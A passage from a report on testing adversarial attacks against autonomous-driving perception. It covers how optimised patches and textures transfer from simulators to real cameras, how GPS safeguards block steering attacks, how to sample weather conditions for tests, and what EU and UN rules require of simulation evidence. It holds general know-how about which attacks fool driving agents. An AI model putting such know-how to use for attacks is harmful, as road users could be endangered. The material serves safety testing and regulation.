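| Learned copy, optimised attack | 2,347 | 4,105 | 4,125 |
| CARLA, same optimised attack | 1,702 | 2,101 | 2,240 |
| CARLA, random attack | 1,193 | 1,476 | 1,158 |

The optimised attacks caused more deviation than random ones in CARLA on all three routes, so their effect was not entirely an artefact of the learned copy. But much of the effect was lost in CARLA. After subtracting the deviation without an attack, about 45% of it remained on the straight route, 28% on the right turn and 30% on the left turn. These estimates are rough because the calculation has to use CARLA's baseline for both renderers. Without the subtraction, the range is 51% to 73%.

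By comparison, Yang and colleagues' five-rectangle patterns still caused 77% to 93% of their original path deviation when only the weather changed. The two studies used different drivers, attacks and measures, so the gap is only suggestive. But Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues kept the map and intended lighting the same, and they attribute the loss to visual imperfections in the learned copy. Switching renderers can evidently greatly weaken an attack even when the weather stays the same.

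The team also attacked a small radio-controlled car that drove itself around an indoor track. Its total deviation was 48 without an attack and 157 in a learned copy of the room with an optimised texture. The deviation rose to 248 when the researchers inserted that texture digitally into the real car's camera feed, but was 76 when they displayed it on a monitor beside the track, with a standard deviation of 48 across attacks. The physical display therefore produced about a quarter of the extra deviation seen in the learned copy, and some of the attacks may have had almost no effect.

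The attack texture shown on the monitor sometimes sent the car off the track, while random textures never did. The researchers suspect that the monitor altered the texture's colours. They used a monitor because a screen produces its own light, which simplified the lighting. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the attack transfers to a real camera, but it provides no evidence about rain or low sun.

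Other comparisons between simulated and physical tests involve detectors, and their results are also mixed. Yuan and Zhang's pasted patches usually matched printed ones, but not in close, oblique views, and RAUCA's advantage over an older texture was smaller on scale models. Both results suggest that testers have to measure agreement separately for each kind of scene, because average agreement can be high even when the simulation is usually wrong in one of them.

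Tools for closer comparisons now exist. *MetAdv* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) connects CARLA to small robots and to commercial cars such as the Tesla Model 3, and lets users set the cloud, fog and position of the sun. A tester can move from pure simulation to real hardware and then to a whole vehicle, but the paper does not report how many attacks still work at each step.

Running a scene in two simulators, as the ensemble method does, is cheaper than using a real car and can expose an artefact of one simulator. It works best if the two use different rendering engines, because simulators built on the same engine could share an artefact and give matching results because of it.

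### When other software overrules the network

Fooling the neural network may not be enough to misdirect the car. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Carnegie Mellon University, November 2025) tested complete driving agents in the CARLA simulator, including the software that acts on the network's output. It attacked three camera-based agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing their code.

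Rails predicts control commands directly. For TCP and NEAT, the researchers attacked the network's waypoints, the points through which the car should drive. A PID controller converts these to steering and throttle commands, using the current error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. Both drivers also have a GPS-based rule that overrides the waypoints if they point too far away from the next target on the route, and steers the car towards that target instead.

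Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three drivers, and did so in three repeats with TCP. A random-noise patch did not stop the car, nor did one optimised without correcting for CARLA's colours and lighting. The simulated light therefore mattered a good deal, although this experiment didn't compare weather conditions.

Patches designed to change the steering all failed at first. On a straight road, they made TCP's network predict a path to the left, but the car kept driving straight. At a right turn, they weakened the predicted turn, but the car still turned normally. When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the patches caused a lane offence. NEAT resisted the patch even without its rules, probably because of its controller.

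The researchers then replaced the network's output with a constant left turn. With the rules switched on, the car still stayed in its lane, so on those roads an attack could not have forced it out even with complete control over the predicted direction. They calculate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the town.

The older driver that Yang and colleagues attacked had no such rule, and nothing checked its steering against a map. We may therefore learn little from their penalties about how often the same rectangles would push TCP off course, at noon or at sunset.

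A safeguard like this can also hide whether an attack transfers between weather conditions. The GPS rule works equally well in sunshine and rain, so a steering attack might score zero in every condition even if it fools the network in all of them. Recording the network's predictions as well as the car's path would reveal this. The rule checks only direction, which may be why it didn't prevent the stopping attacks. A test that counts only collisions and lane violations could also miss stopping attacks.

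Replaying these particular patches in other weather would probably exaggerate how well their effect persists. CARLA's daylight bleached the colours, so the researchers switched off the lighting effects on the patches, which then showed their own colours regardless of the light. At sunset, real paint would darken with the road, but these patches would stay as bright as before.

Another study, *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), suggests that safeguards may reduce the damage from disturbed camera images. It tested the driving models TransFuser and InterFuser on one 1,130-metre route in CARLA. When the researchers blurred every fourth frame, TransFuser's driving score fell from 100 to 18 and InterFuser's from 74 to 26. They credit InterFuser's safety controller, which restricts risky commands, with limiting the drop in its score. Blurring every frame brought both scores close to zero.

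The experiment can't establish how much the controller helped, because the two drivers differ in other ways too and the scores appear to come from single drives. The scores also vary widely. InterFuser scored 100 in three of its attacked drives but 74 without an attack, when its cautious driving made it run out of time.

With attacks that hide objects, too, a large detection error can have little effect on how the car drives. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, cite earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time, yet sometimes had no effect on the full driving system. Such a system also tracks objects over time, so it can still account for a car that the detector misses in a few frames. The vehicle textures that worked in every kind of weather may therefore cause fewer crashes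 than their detection scores suggest.

### Which conditions should a tester run?

Even a perfect simulator gives results only for the conditions that someone runs. Suppose a tester varies cloud, rainfall, surface water, fog and the height of the sun, each at four levels. The number of combinations is

4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 4⁵ = 1,024 conditions per scenario.

With 40 roads and ten drives per condition, as in Yang and colleagues' main experiment, that makes 409,600 drives. At 20 to 40 seconds each, they would take 95 to 190 days on one machine. Adding the unattacked baseline and the random-pattern control would triple the time.

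Even a full grid of weather settings could miss an ordinary sunset. Four evenly spaced sun altitudes between CARLA's limits are −90, −30, 30 and 90 degrees. Two of these are night, and CARLA's sunset presets, at 15 degrees, fall between −30 and 30. Choosing the levels unevenly would fix this, but a full grid always leaves the conditions between its levels untested.

Pairwise sampling needs far fewer runs because it only requires every level of each setting to appear at least once with every level of each other setting. Five settings form 10 pairs, and each pair has 16 combinations of levels, for a total of 160. Each run covers 10 of these combinations, so the minimum is 16 runs. An orthogonal array, a standard design, achieves this minimum.

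Those 16 runs would include a wet road under a high sun, the combination behind one of Acero's attacks on openpilot, but only once, with one particular level each of cloud, rainfall and fog. If that run had full cloud, there would be no glare and the attack would fail. A failure that depends on three conditions each being at a particular level has only a one-in-four chance of appearing in the 16 runs.

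Latin hypercube sampling covers the whole range of each setting instead of a few levels. The tester divides each range into as many equal slices as there are runs, uses each slice once and combines the slices of different settings at random. With 16 runs, each slice of sun altitude is 11.25 degrees wide, so exactly two runs have the sun between 0 and 22.5 degrees. This method works well for failures that depend mainly on one setting.

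Testing a small sample of conditions is less reliable for finding failures that occur under only a few combinations of settings. If a car fails in 5% of conditions, the chance that 16 random runs all miss the failure is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 random runs. A Latin hypercube sample, which spreads the runs evenly across the range of each setting, does little better when the failure depends on several settings at once.

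Adaptive search uses earlier results to choose the next condition, so a few near misses can guide it to a failure. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues provide some evidence for this approach, though they searched over the colours and positions of objects, not weather. In their learned copy of CARLA, the best of 50 random attacks left the driver close to its normal deviation on the straight route and the left turn. A gradient search with 50 steps roughly doubled the deviation on the straight route and nearly tripled it on the left turn. A tester using only random search might have passed the driver on both routes. The advantage would probably be smaller with only five weather settings, because random search works much better with so few options.

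An adaptive search may also keep finding variations of the same kind of failure, as with Acero's 341 attacks, which fell into 28 groups. It can miss a failure that has no near misses around it. Because the search is designed to find failures, the share of its runs that fail is not an estimate of how often the car would fail in ordinary use.

| Method | Runs per scenario | What it covers | What it can miss |
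|---|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 1,024 | Every combination of the chosen levels | Failures between levels |
| Pairwise sampling | 16 | Every pair of levels | Failures that need three or more particular levels |
| Latin hypercube | Any number | The full range of each setting | Small regions that depend on several settings |
| Adaptive search | Any number, in sequence | Areas near earlier failures | Isolated failures and other kinds of failure |

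A tester can combine the methods, for instance by starting with a Latin hypercube sample and running adaptive searches from its worst results. The tester could then estimate the failure rate from a separate random sample, weighted by how often each kind of weather occurs.

None of these methods replaces searching for new attacks in each condition, because they only choose where to test an existing one.

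### What regulators require

Regulators accept simulation as one kind of evidence among several. In June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, voted for the first global rules on fully automated driving. The Korea Herald reports in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* that the forum passed identical rules under two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United States, China and Canada voted under the 1998 agreement, which doesn't include mutual recognition.

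UN Regulation No. 185, the version of the rules under the 1958 agreement, is not yet in force, although news reports described the rules as adopted. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect after that, probably at the end of January 2027.

The new rules require manufacturers to ensure that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The draft also applied this requirement to track and road tests, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The proposed parallel regulation under the 1998 agreement combines virtual, track and real-world testing, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

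According to a March 2026 meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, the draft rules relied more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release than on strict test methods and pass marks. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The weather conditions a manufacturer has to test presumably depend on that argument and on the operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer declares the system can drive.

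Three proposals from the drafting process, all listed on GlobalAutoRegs, would have made this more concrete. One would have let assessors request variations of a test, including its environmental assumptions, within the declared domain or at its limits. A European Commission proposal from April 2026 would have let assessors run confirmatory tests virtually, provided the tests stayed within the simulator's scope and capability. A proposal from June would have required manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Manufacturers using CARLA would then have to document that rain does not make the tyres slip.

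EU Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, is already in force and is more explicit. It allows simulation especially for scenarios that are difficult to create on a track or a real road (EUR-Lex). Manufacturers must demonstrate the simulation tool's scope and its validity for the scenario concerned, and show that its results correlate with physical tests. Simulation may not replace the required physical tests or be the sole basis for approval. The European Commission's 2026 amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, added requirements for automated parking and left these provisions unchanged.

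The EU regulation requires tests in different environmental conditions, including weather and light, within the declared domain. The manufacturer must also satisfy the authority that the vehicle stays under safe control in untested conditions. The authority chooses combinations of test parameters that give sufficient coverage, and the regulation lists brightness as a relevant parameter. These clauses set no minimum number of conditions and prescribe no sampling method, so 16 well-chosen conditions might satisfy one authority but not another.

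They also don't specify whether a manufacturer has to validate its simulator separately for each kind of weather. The phrase "validity for the scenario concerned" supports reading them as requiring this, since a simulator that matches a dry track at noon may render a wet road at night badly. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reports that weather and surface materials can be hard to simulate realistically, which is a practical argument for that reading.

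The international standard ISO 34502 describes a framework for evaluating safety with scenarios. ISO 34503 provides a common way to describe an operational design domain, including weather and illumination. A manufacturer can use it to specify "rain" or "low light" precisely, but the standard does not prescribe the tests.

Deliberate attacks mostly come under separate cybersecurity rules. The EU regulation requires assessors to be able to link their work to UN Regulation No. 155 and the standard ISO/SAE 21434, both on vehicle cybersecurity. Its clause on robust perception covers malfunctioning sensor data and adverse environmental conditions, but not patterns designed to fool a camera. Painted roads don't fit clearly into either category, because the attacker never touches the vehicle's software and the camera works as intended. A manufacturer could therefore test thoroughly for rain and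 for hacking without testing an optimised pattern in the rain.

### Finding faults and showing safety

There is a strong case for using simulation to find faults, because false alarms take fairly little work to check. A simulated failure gives engineers something specific to test. If only one in four simulated failures recurs on a test track, engineers need about four track tests for each real fault, which is far less work than waiting for the fault to appear in traffic. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues cite an estimate that certifying a car by road driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles.

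Even this use carries some risk. Developers who retrain a driving system on every simulated failure may teach it to handle one renderer's artefacts, and its simulated scores will improve even if the real car drives no better. Testing the system on scenes kept out of training, in another simulator or on a track, would reveal this.

Treating simulation as evidence of safety requires more, because the simulator then has to be right when the car passes. A simple inequality shows the difficulty:

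P(fails on road) ≤ P(fails in simulator) + P(fails on road but passes in simulator)

If a random sample of tests has no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests. After 3,000 simulated drives without a failure, the first term, the failure rate in the simulator, is therefore at most about 0.1%. If the manufacturer also runs 150 scenes both in the simulator and with a real car, and the real car never fails where the simulated one passed, the second term, the rate of such mismatches, is at most about 2%. The failure rate on the road could therefore still be as high as 2.1%. More matched physical tests would lower that figure, but a million more simulated drives would barely change it.

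The weather in those physical tests matters as much as their number. If all 150 took place in dry daylight, they place no limit on the second term for rain or darkness, no matter how many rainy nights the manufacturer simulates. The EU requires simulations to correlate with physical tests, but this addresses the problem only if authorities apply the requirement to each kind of weather in which they rely on simulation.

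Supporters of simulation can fairly answer that physical tests have the same gaps, since nobody can drive a real car through 1,024 kinds of weather on 40 roads. A simulator that matches real roads in light mist and in thick fog provides some evidence about moderate fog. This argument works better for gradual changes than for glare, which can appear and vanish as the sun rises or sinks a few degrees.

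It is weaker still for deliberate attacks. The inequality applies to scenes drawn at random, but an attacker chooses the pattern, the road and perhaps the time of day. A driver that fails in one scene out of 10,000 may be acceptable in ordinary traffic if such scenes are rare and the failures mild, but an attacker who knows which scene causes the failure can recreate it repeatedly.
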